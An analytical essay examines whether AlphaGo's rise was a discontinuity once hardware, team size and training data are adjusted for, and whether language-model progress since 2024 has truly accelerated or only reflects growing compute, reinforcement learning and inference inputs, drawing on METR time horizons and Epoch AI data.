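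Go players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 board, with about 250 legal moves per turn, compared with about 35 in chess. A program can search only a tiny fraction of the possible games. From 2006 the best programs used Monte Carlo tree search, which evaluates a position by simulating many games from it. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo added two neural networks to this search. The policy network, trained on human games, suggests promising moves. The value network, trained on games AlphaGo played against itself, estimates who will win. AlphaGo averages that estimate with the result of a quick simulated game.

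### The jump by date

DeepMind held a tournament between AlphaGo and the strongest existing programs, allowing about five seconds a move, and set the rating scale so that Fan Hui's rating was 2,908.

| Program | CPUs | GPUs | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GnuGo | 1 | 0 | 431 |
| Fuego | 16 | 0 | 1,148 |
| Pachi | 16 | 0 | 1,298 |
| Zen | 8 | 0 | 1,888 |
| Crazy Stone | 32 | 0 | 1,929 |
| AlphaGo, one machine | 48 | 8 | 2,890 |
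| AlphaGo, many machines | 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 |

Running on one machine, AlphaGo won 494 of its 495 games against other programs. It was rated 961 points above Crazy Stone. Silver and colleagues equate 230 points with roughly one amateur rank, or dan, so AlphaGo was about four dan ahead.

Thompson and colleagues found that Go programs had gained an average of 84 Elo points a year since the 1970s. At that rate, 961 points is about 11 years of progress, and the 1,211-point lead of the many-machine version is about 14. Either would pass the ten-year threshold that AI Impacts uses for a discontinuity, but not by much. The conversion is rough because Thompson and colleagues turned human ranks into ratings using the European Go Federation's scale, whereas DeepMind calculated ratings from its own games, and a point may not represent the same difference in skill on both scales.

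AI Impacts hasn't published its own figure for AlphaGo, and its 21 case studies of possible discontinuities don't include Go. Its separate page, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020), reports that programs had passed beginner level by 1987 and became superhuman in 2017, so the crossing took more than 30 years. Progress can be slow across the whole human range and still include a large step near the top.

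Whether AlphaGo was ahead of trend also depends on when the analyst draws the trend. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the progress of Go programs and predicted that they would become superhuman in four years. Brundage counts this as one year too early, and Grace's date of 2017 would make it two, so AlphaGo was not ahead of the 2011 trend. But progress slowed after Yamashita's forecast, and Brundage thinks that someone who repeated the exercise a year before AlphaGo would probably have predicted a later date. Some of AlphaGo's apparent jump therefore made up for the earlier slowdown.

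One successful forecast is weak evidence, since people tend to remember the forecasts that came close. Expert opinion isn't much better, because experts disagreed. DeepMind wrote that people had thought the win over a professional was at least a decade away, and Crazy Stone's designer, Rémi Coulom, had said something similar. But Michael Bowling, who had built a program that essentially solved a form of poker, told Brundage in 2015 that superhuman Go was at most five years away. Brundage knew of no rigorous survey of expert opinion.

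### The jump by hardware

Brundage argued that hardware explained a lot of the jump. DeepMind had tested AlphaGo on machines of different sizes, giving it two seconds a move. The smallest version used 48 CPUs and one GPU (a chip that runs neural networks quickly) and had a rating of 2,181. The largest used 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs and had a rating of 3,168.

Brundage considered the smallest version of AlphaGo "only slightly" better than Crazy Stone and Zen, and possibly no better than the newest Zen. In January 2016, an experimental version of Zen, reportedly with neural networks, had briefly reached 7 dan on the online Go server KGS, one dan above the version DeepMind tested. Adding 230 points to the older Zen's rating for the extra dan gives about 2,120, 60 points below the smallest AlphaGo.

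From the smallest version of AlphaGo to the largest, the number of GPUs rose 280-fold, or 2.45 orders of magnitude, and the rating rose by 987 points. That is 403 points for each tenfold increase in GPUs, or 616 for each tenfold increase in CPUs, which rose 40-fold. Thompson and colleagues fitted a line to 104 results from Go programs and got 246 points for each tenfold increase in computing power. AlphaGo therefore seems to have gained far more from hardware than Go programs usually do, but its gain per tenfold increase varied greatly along the curve.

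| Change in hardware | Elo gain | Gain per tenfold increase in GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 GPUs, 48 CPUs | 557 | 1,850 |
| 2 to 8 GPUs, 48 CPUs | 152 | 252 |
| 8 to 280 GPUs, 48 to 1,920 CPUs | 278 | 180 |
| Whole range | 987 | 403 |

More than half of the gain came from adding a second GPU. A single GPU was probably too slow for a program running 40 search threads. A version with eight GPUs but only one search thread was almost as weak as the single-GPU version, with an Elo rating of 2,203. Both versions had a poor balance of GPUs and search threads, so their ratings are weak evidence of how a well-designed small AlphaGo would have played. Beyond eight GPUs, each tenfold increase in GPUs added about 180 Elo points, somewhat less than the average for Go programs.

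It is hard to say how much of AlphaGo's lead was due to hardware. In the tournament, the many-machine version was 1,211 Elo points ahead of Crazy Stone. Moving it to one machine removes 250 points, or 21% of the lead. Cutting that machine from eight GPUs to one removes another 709, which brings hardware's share to 79%. The share varies so much because the neural networks were too slow to be of much use without enough GPUs, while GPUs would have done nothing for a program without the networks.

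Calling the smallest AlphaGo "only slightly" better than Crazy Stone seems too harsh. The last 252 points correspond to winning about 81% of games, and the smallest AlphaGo reached its rating with less time per move than Crazy Stone had.

Thompson and colleagues' line can also be used to predict AlphaGo's strength. Suppose each GPU is worth 100 CPUs. One-machine AlphaGo then had about 26 times Crazy Stone's hardware, which would account for 350 points of its 961-point lead. The many-machine version had almost 600 times as much, which would account for about 680 points of its 1,211-point lead. In both cases, better algorithms and other factors would have to explain the remaining 500-plus points, or over two dan.

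A lead of 500 points is less remarkable than it sounds, because computing power explains only about half of the variation in Go ratings (R² = 0.49), compared with 88% in chess. A typical program is about 400 points away from the line. However, that scatter includes good and bad programs from three decades, whereas AlphaGo was 500 points further above the line than the best of its rivals. (Thompson and colleagues also report that Go computing power grew a hundred-billion-fold after 1990 and that it doubled every year. These can't both be right, so the fitted slope is safer to use than any yearly rate.)

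Some evidence also counts against hardware as the main explanation. Facebook's program, darkfmcts3, used up to 64 GPUs, eight times as many as single-machine AlphaGo, although it had only 8 CPUs. It reached 5 dan on KGS, below Crazy Stone's best rank. DeepMind also tested AlphaGo with parts removed. With 48 CPUs and no neural networks, its rating was 1,457. Adding the policy network raised it to 2,416, and then also adding the value network raised it to 2,890. The 1,433-point gain overstates the networks' contribution, since Crazy Stone had reached 1,929 without them.

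Hardware can also be measured in more than one way. Silver and colleagues point out that AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue did against Kasparov. But Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo used at least 7,500 times Deep Blue's computing power when it beat Lee. AlphaGo would therefore be far to the left of Deep Blue if the axis were positions evaluated, as in the chess data, and far to the right if it were arithmetic operations.

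### The jump by effort

According to Brundage, 15 to 20 people worked on AlphaGo, compared with one or two on Facebook's program, so DeepMind's team was 7.5 to 20 times as large. If progress were proportional to labour, DeepMind's team could do in one year what Facebook's would do in 7.5 to 20. AlphaGo's lead of 11 years of average progress would then be about what we'd expect from a team of that size.

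It is generous to assume that progress rises in proportion to team size. If researchers duplicate one another's work and output rises only with the square root of team size, DeepMind's advantage falls to between 2.7 and 4.5 years of progress per year, which would explain less than half of the lead. The calculation also treats the average of 84 points a year as the output of one small team, although many teams contributed to it. Headcount is also a poor measure of effort, because it leaves out how long each person worked and counts everyone equally, even though David Silver and Aja Huang brought a lot of experience with computer Go.

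The apparent sharpness also depends on which effort the analyst counts. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes Yudkowsky's argument that AlphaGo contained very little innovation once you include the general deep-learning technology it relied on, "yet it broke trends on Go performance". If the axis covers all AI research, a small addition to the total produced a huge gain at Go. If it covers only work on combining deep networks with Go programs, the total was tiny before about 2014, and DeepMind increased it many times over. The narrow count is better for predicting what a large team could achieve on a neglected problem, while Yudkowsky's broad count is better for judging whether general progress in AI gives any warning about a particular skill.

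Issawiki also raises the question of whether there was a jump inside DeepMind. If the team's prototypes improved gradually, outsiders saw a jump mainly because they saw only the finished program. DeepMind tested versions of the final program with parts removed, and their ratings of 1,457, 2,177, 2,416 and 2,890 show that intermediate strength was possible. But because these versions were made from the final program, their ratings don't show how its strength rose during development.

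### AlphaGo Zero and the role of algorithms

Brundage suspected that human games might explain some of AlphaGo's strength. Its policy network had trained on 160,000 games from KGS. He wrote that nobody would know how much these games mattered until DeepMind trained a version entirely through self-play.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind trained without human games. In May 2017, an earlier version of AlphaGo had beaten Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player. AlphaGo Zero beat that version in 89 games out of 100, which implies a lead of about 360 Elo points. Human games weren't necessary for superhuman play, so exceptional access to data is a weak explanation for AlphaGo's success.

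Thompson and colleagues give AlphaGo Zero's rating as 5,135, compared with 3,800 for the human champion Shin Jinseo. If that is comparable with DeepMind's earlier ratings, AlphaGo gained about 2,000 points in the two years after the match with Fan Hui, which would have taken 24 years at the old average of 84 points a year. On the date plot, the win over Fan Hui then looks like the start of a much steeper climb rather than an isolated step.

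Algorithms account for only part of the climb, though, because training compute also rose. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) puts AlphaGo Zero's training at 1,860 petaflop/s-days, or about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, which is half as much as GPT-3 needed three years later. DeepMind trained the original AlphaGo's networks on 50 GPUs for a total of about 29 days. OpenAI assumes that GPUs of that period could do 5 to 10 trillion operations a second and that training typically achieved a third of that rate. On those assumptions, the original AlphaGo took 2 to 5 petaflop/s-days, not counting the computing used to generate its self-play games. AlphaGo Zero therefore used roughly 400 to 800 times as much training compute.

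Better algorithms probably made it useful to train with that much compute. According to OpenAI, very large training runs had limited value between 2014 and 2016, because splitting the work across more chips brought diminishing returns. Newer methods greatly increased the amount of compute that could be used effectively for some applications, and OpenAI calls AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero the most visible example. An analyst who kept the 2015 algorithm might find that hundreds of times more compute produced a much smaller gain in playing strength.

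### Does a jump in spending count as a jump in progress?

Brundage concluded that people should be slightly less impressed by AlphaGo after adjusting for hardware, data and effort, and he thought it wasn't obvious that AlphaGo had beaten a properly adjusted trend. He recommended tracking several states of the art, such as the best performance on a small budget and the best on a large one. Comparing Crazy Stone with the version of AlphaGo that ran on many machines mixes small-budget and large-budget performance.

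This answer is useful for judging whether a new idea transformed Go programs overnight, but less useful to someone who has to deal with the result. AlphaGo could be exactly on trend for its inputs and still be a jump by date, like the imagined chess team that moved overnight to faster hardware. The adjustment attributes that jump to a jump in inputs, which came from DeepMind's decision to put far more people and chips into Go than anyone had before. Outsiders had little notice of what that decision would produce, because DeepMind published the Fan Hui result in late January 2016, more than three months after the match.

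Chess provides a smaller example. In *Performance Trends in AI*, the blogger srconstantin (2017) links a 2008 jump in chess ratings to a jump in hardware. The program involved used conventional tree search without deep learning.

The spending itself was partly predictable. OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown about tenfold a year since 2012, mainly because researchers used more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. It was therefore likely that somebody would soon attempt something very large, but harder to guess that they would choose Go. Brundage reports that game-AI experts who met about a year before AlphaGo generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress. A forecaster could therefore have predicted, without knowing the date, that programs would improve quickly once a rich company decided to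 try.

Jumps of this kind can happen only when people are spending less on a problem than somebody could afford to spend. In Go the gap was very large. Carey estimates that AlphaGo Zero's computing cost about $10 million, or 0.06% of Google's research and development budget for 2017. A question on Issawiki is whether Go would have seen a discontinuity if there had been an economic incentive to play it well. The discontinuity would probably have been smaller, because rival companies would already have been spending heavily.

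Hardware also improves while nobody is working on a problem, so a later start can produce a larger jump. Brundage suggests that if DeepMind had started 10 or 20 years later with the same algorithms, better hardware might have taken it from amateur to superhuman play in one step. Carey's figures imply that the price of computing falls tenfold every 4 to 12 years, so after a ten-year wait the same money would have bought 7 to 300 times as much computing. At 180 rating points for each tenfold increase, the largest version of AlphaGo would have been 150 to 450 points stronger. At the upper end of that range, its rating would have been above 3,600 when it first appeared, compared with Brundage's figure of around 3,500 for Lee Sedol.

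## Whether progress sped up after 2024 or its inputs did

Adjusting for hardware and effort shrinks AlphaGo's jump but doesn't remove it. Changes in input may also explain the speedup in language models, which spans a longer period. Plotted against the date, their progress has been faster since about 2024, but developers also changed what they put into the models around then. Each unit of input may have produced more progress, or developers may just have used more input.

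### The evidence by date

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced METR's time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, for which they timed skilled people on software and research tasks. They found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and noted that growth might have sped up in 2024.

In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks. The table shows how the doubling time depends on the tasks and the starting year.

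| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6x |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9x |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17x |

The rows overlap, so 196 days is an average that includes the recent models, and the pace before 2024 was slower than that.

The new tasks account for some of the speed-up. They lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes the trend line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The set now has 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR has timed people on only 5 of them and estimated the times for the rest.

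METR later lowered its values for recent models by up to 20%, or about a third of one doubling, which hardly changes the trend. METR's shortage of hard tasks is a bigger problem. According to Globaia, METR's chart had reached about 17 hours by April 2026, and METR flags anything above 16 hours as less reliable.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) updated METR's measurements. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or 110 days. No model met the standard on tasks that depend on judgment. These figures are second-hand, but they fit the faster trend, with a doubling time of 89 days, better than the old one, with a doubling time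 of 196 days. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025. By September 2026, when Astra came out, the faster trend would have taken that to about 49 hours and the old one to about 15.

Epoch AI estimates that its index grew by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, a 90% acceleration. The same analysis found that METR's time horizons accelerated by 40%, starting in October 2024.

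Reasoning models are the obvious explanation, although the first one, OpenAI's o1-preview, appeared in September 2024, five months after the break in the index. The date of the break may be imprecise, since Epoch AI acknowledges that its method identifies a single point where the rate changes, while a real acceleration might be more gradual.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested which kind of curve would have made the best forecasts. It fitted eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to results up to a given date and checked them against the next six months of results. It did this for Epoch's index, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of maths tests, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a coding test.

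On the first three measures, the best forecasts came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several curves that bend upwards did nearly as well, so the data don't give a precise growth rate. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line with no acceleration did best.

If the two-line description is right, the frontier accelerated by moving from one line to a steeper one, without either line bending. Total revenue across companies can accelerate in the same way. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Frontier companies' combined revenue growth, excluding Google's Gemini, rose from 3.2-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised eightfold in early 2026. Much of that acceleration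 comes from Anthropic's growing share of the total.

### Measuring from a slow year

The size of the acceleration also depends on which earlier period it is compared with. The table uses scores from Epoch AI's data, starting with Google's GLaM.

| From | To | Points gained | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLaM, December 2021 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 16.8 | 13.4 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
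| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 26.7 | 16.6 |

On these figures, the frontier rose almost as fast before GPT-4 as it has since April 2024. The earlier average of 8 points a year covers both that rise and a year when hardly any model beat GPT-4. But the early scores are uncertain. GLaM's confidence interval runs from 89 to 116, and Epoch AI advises caution with any score before 2023. Measured from GPT-3.5 in March 2022, the frontier rose only about 7 points a year up to GPT-4.

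METR's data show the same slow year. The time horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 5 or 6 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024, which is less than one doubling in 14 months. It then doubled about six times in the next 18 months. A trend that starts near the end of the slow period will look very fast.

METR raises a similar concern about its work at Anthropic, where it found that the company's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warns that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, and that the index, which covers tasks that are easy to check, could overstate the improvement.

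The apparent acceleration also depends on the vertical scale. The essay *General capability* compares Epoch's index to IQ, because modelling assumptions determine the spacing between scores. If the upper part of the scale were stretched, the later trend would look steeper. METR's horizon is measured in a natural unit, human time, so it is reassuring that it shows an acceleration too. But both measures rely heavily on programming, and the acceleration may be smaller on work that computers can't easily check.

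### Why trends can't separate compute from the date

Let Y be the time horizon, C training compute, and A the efficiency of algorithms, so that AC is effective compute. Suppose the horizon follows a power law:

log Y = α + γ(log A + log C),

where α and γ are constants. If log C grows by g a year and log A by h a year, the slope of log Y against the date is

γ(g + h),

and its slope against log C is

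γ(g + h) / g.

Both plots are straight lines and fit equally well, but neither can be used to estimate γ or h separately. The points would be in the same places if compute mattered a lot and algorithms improved slowly, or if compute mattered less and algorithms improved quickly.

For example, the horizon has grown 3.6-fold a year since 2019, while training compute has grown about fivefold, so each tenfold increase in compute has accompanied a 6.3-fold increase in the horizon. Whitfill and colleagues estimate the effect of compute from models that share the same algorithms, and their slope implies that ten times the compute alone would lengthen the horizon only 2.8-fold. On their estimate, the rest of the increase comes from algorithms that improved over the same years.

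An upward bend after 2024 could come from a rise in g, h or γ. If g hadn't changed, the bend would also appear when capability is plotted against log training compute. Epoch AI's estimate of fivefold growth since 2020 suggests that g hasn't risen much, but it is an average over several years and depends on the models whose compute outsiders can estimate. The largest run of known size, Grok 4's, dates from 2025. Nobody outside the laboratories can confidently make the compute plot for the closed models that set the records in 2026.

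One large training run could also create a temporary bend in the curve. Todd suggests that Anthropic may have increased training compute by an unusual amount for Claude Mythos Preview. The model costs about five times as much to use as its predecessor, so it may be about five times as large. If Anthropic trained it on the same amount of data, compute would have risen about fivefold, or about a year's worth of growth. If the data grew in proportion, compute would have risen 25-fold, or two years' worth. Progress plotted by date would then look fast for one release and slow afterwards, while staying on trend when plotted against compute. Todd also thinks the result could be a fluke, since it is only one data point.

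### What training compute leaves out

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 scores 150.0 on Epoch's index and GPT-4.5 scores 137.2. On a plot of index score against training compute, the line from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 goes up and to the left.

This comparison overstates how far the frontier moved. OpenAI's o1 had already scored 142.3 two months before GPT-4.5 came out, and the rise from o1 to GPT-5 was about 12 points a year, a bit below the recent trend. But GPT-5 is a reasoning model, unlike GPT-4.5, so the pair does show that total training compute can be a poor guide to ability when developers change how they train.

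Reinforcement learning is part of the reason. Ord points out that it used so little compute at first that developers could multiply that compute by 10 or 100 before doubling a model's total training compute. The table shows this for a model whose reinforcement learning starts at 1% of its training compute and whose pre-training compute stays fixed.

| Reinforcement learning compute | Total training compute | Increase in total from the row above |
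|---|---|---|
| 1x | 1.00x | |
| 10x | 1.09x | 1.1x |
| 100x | 1.99x | 1.8x |
| 1,000x | 11x | 5.5x |
| 10,000x | 101x | 9.2x |

Suppose every tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute improves a model by the same amount. The first two increases would look almost vertical on a plot against total training compute, because together they only double that total. Later increases would look gradual. A plot against reinforcement learning compute would be a straight line throughout.

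If scaling up reinforcement learning was the main cause of the acceleration, progress should slow once it takes up much of the training budget. The post *METR Time Horizons* predicts this will happen in 2026 or 2027. The reported doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) doesn't show much of a slowdown yet. It is longer than the 89 days in METR's January table, but METR changed the tasks in between.

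The training axis also omits inference compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 141.6 on Epoch's index, 7.5 points more than the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released four months earlier. If Ord is right that the newer model started from the older one, the two shared most of their pre-training. He attributed most of the newer model's gains on three tests to longer answers, so the improvement would look more gradual when plotted against inference compute.

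WeirdML V2 provides weak evidence for this explanation. It is the one measure on which Epoch AI found no acceleration, and it limits what extra spending can achieve by giving a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. But developers may have trained less for that kind of test. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real change of pace would be hard to detect.

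Adding reinforcement learning and inference compute as two more axes would not be enough either, because developers increased both within the same few months, just as models began to write out their reasoning. On a plot of public models, these three changes would be nearly as hard to separate as compute and the date.

### A model in which compute sets the pace

Whitfill and colleagues separate compute from algorithms by assuming that compute drives both. Their argument has four steps.

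1. The horizon depends on effective compute, so Y = F(AC) for some function F.
2. Algorithms improve because developers run experiments. With experimental compute E, dA/dt is proportional to A^(1−β) · E^λ, where β and λ have the same roles as in the model of research effort.
3. If E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E.
4. If training and experiments each take a constant share of research compute, the growth rate of the horizon is γ(1 + λ/β) times the growth rate of research compute.

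Here γ is the percentage gain in the horizon from 1% more training compute, with algorithms held fixed. For the horizon and research compute to both grow steadily, γ must be constant, which makes F a power law. In the model, the horizon's growth is therefore proportional to compute growth.

The compute figures are for OpenAI alone. Whitfill and colleagues took its 2018–2025 spending from tax filings and Epoch AI's estimates, then converted dollars into FLOP by guessing which chips it used, what they cost and how heavily it used them. The resulting compute line has almost the same slope as the time-horizon line.

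The researchers could test one part of the model directly. If γ is constant, log horizon should rise linearly with log compute among models that share the same algorithms. The Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families each include several sizes trained in nearly the same way. METR ran the Llama models on its own tasks, though less carefully than usual, and the researchers inferred the other horizons from benchmark scores.

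A single slope fitted the 30 data points well (R² = 0.906, or 0.949 after adjusting for how each model balanced data and parameters). The estimated γ was 0.454.

The straight line supports a constant γ, but it would fit any theory with a constant γ, so it can't show whether experimental compute is what improves algorithms. The slope also gives a rough estimate of algorithmic progress of 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

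The same slope gives the input growth needed to explain the faster trend since 2024. If γ is still 0.454, a horizon that grows 17-fold a year needs effective compute to grow about 540-fold a year. If training compute grows fivefold, algorithmic efficiency would have to improve more than 100-fold a year. The 3.6-month doubling time would still require about a 32-fold improvement. Published estimates of algorithmic progress don't go above tenfold a year.

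Research compute, the model's other possible explanation, doesn't do much to explain the speedup. OpenAI's research compute grew at about the same rate as the horizon until 2025, so its growth would have had to rise to between 10-fold and 17-fold a year to account for the horizon's faster growth.

More likely, the old relationship between compute and the horizon has changed. Reinforcement learning may have given models a one-time jump, a higher γ, or both. Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 can't show either change, because neither is a family of reasoning models. The acceleration would then be real, in that developers would be getting more from each unit of training compute, although some of it depends on customers paying for more inference.

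### The forecast and the horizons reported since

The forecast that models will complete month-long tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029, assumes that OpenAI's compute growth slows from about 2028. Because that slowdown hasn't started, horizons measured in 2026 can't test its effect. They can still be compared with the trend that both dates are extrapolated from, and the latest models seem to be well ahead of that trend.

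If the best model could do a working week's task in September 2026, task length would need to double about twice more to reach a working month. That would happen in spring 2027 if each doubling took 3.6 months, or around the end of 2027 at the old rate of seven months. Either way, models would reach month-long tasks before the projected slowdown begins, so slower compute growth would mainly delay longer tasks and higher reliability.

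The compute projections may also be out of date. They come from a September 2025 report on OpenAI's spending plans, and the revenue growth Todd describes gives developers more money for compute. If the slowdown starts later than 2028, the delays will be shorter.

The appendices test two other assumptions. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference, because halving compute growth would still slow the horizon's growth by about 45%, instead of 50%. Letting γ fall as compute rises matters much more. That version fits the Llama and Qwen data slightly better (R² = 0.972) and lengthens the delay for week-long tasks from two years to seven. It looks too pessimistic, because METR's November results suggest that models can already do week-long tasks.

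METR's finding that Anthropic's progress nearly doubled in pace without faster growth in training compute is harder to reconcile with the model. Whitfill and colleagues' equation could still produce this result if only experimental compute had grown faster. With their value of 0.95 for λ/β, the growth rate of experimental compute would have to rise about 2.8-fold to make effective compute grow 1.9 times as fast. If experimental compute had been growing fivefold a year, it would now have to grow almost 100-fold a year. This is very unlikely, so something the model leaves out, such as AI systems doing research, probably contributed.

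That conclusion depends partly on models the public hasn't seen. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October 2026. Mowshowitz says the public models alone could instead be read as showing one step up at Mythos and no other change of pace. Todd attributes the Mythos step to an unusually large training run, so the public data are compatible with either a jump in inputs or faster progress for the same inputs.

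### Data that would settle it

It would help most if developers disclosed their compute separately for pre-training, reinforcement learning, experiments and inference, because a single total hides the shift between them. Anthropic gave METR much of this data, including training compute in several areas and the past efficiency of its algorithms, but kept most of the key evidence out of the public report. With similar data for several developers, researchers could plot Epoch's index against each input and see which inputs make the 2024 bend disappear.

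Rerunning older algorithms with more compute would separate the effects of compute and algorithms more directly. Whitfill and colleagues' slope implies that retraining GPT-4 with the same algorithms and 100 times the compute would raise its horizon from 3.5 minutes to about 28. If the retrained model could instead do tasks that take many hours, compute would explain far more of the progress than they estimate. Researchers would also need to train small models with current methods, since a new method's advantage can grow with scale. Laboratories have little commercial reason to spend a frontier budget on old algorithms, so the evidence will probably come from smaller runs.

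Scores at a fixed cost would show how much of the acceleration comes from inference. A tester would run models from 2023 to 2026 on the same tasks at several budgets and compare the whole curves. If the acceleration disappeared at equal budgets, spending more on each answer would explain it; otherwise, training must have improved what models can do with the same money. This test would be best done soon, because old models don't stay available. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models in January 2026, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the others.
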